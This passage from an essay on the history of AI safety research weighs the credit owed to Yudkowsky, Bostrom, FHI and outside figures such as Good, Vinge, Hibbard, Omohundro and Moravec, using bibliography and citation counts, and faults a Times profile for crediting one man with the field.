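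Even *Creating Friendly AI*, the first major text in the founder-centred history, draws on Bostrom's concept of existential risk. A fair account would credit Yudkowsky with the design and Bostrom with the way of describing the stakes.

Neither of these influences came from Oxford, since Bostrom was in London in 1998 and at Yale in 2001. For the field's first years, then, founder-centred histories mostly undercount Bostrom as an individual, and it would also be wrong to correct them by crediting Oxford or FHI.

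The case that these histories undercount FHI itself is much stronger for later years. FHI organised the 2008 conference and produced the book of essays that brought Yudkowsky's work to academic readers. Bostrom then named the two theses there and wrote the book that made the subject widely known. A writer who covers the years up to 2014 or later and mentions none of this gives FHI too little credit under every rule. The Times reporter covers the years up to 2025 in a profile of one man. The profile could reasonably leave out most of FHI's work, but not while crediting him with the whole field.

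### People outside both institutes

Some of the credit belongs to people outside the two institutes, which a comparison of only those two can obscure. In the bibliography that the Singularity Institute compiled in 2012, 60 of the 82 works (73%) came from neither institute, as did 25 of the 31 works (81%) from 2005 or earlier. The compilers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the outsiders' share.

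Any short history should include at least five of these outsiders: Good, Vinge, Hibbard, Omohundro and Hans Moravec, a roboticist who made early forecasts of when computers would match the human brain.

The usual accounts rarely mention these five people. The Times reporter names none of them, and neither do Roytburg and Miller in their sketch of how AI safety began. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan names Omohundro, but as a speaker at the institute's own conference. Jehn and colleagues trace the study of global dangers in general, rather than of AI, further back to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell, and Isaac Asimov's book on possible catastrophes.

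Reference counts can correct some of this, because they aren't limited to two institutions. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter on AI has as many entries each for Moravec and Hibbard as for Bostrom, so by that measure a historian who adds Bostrom has as much reason to add them.
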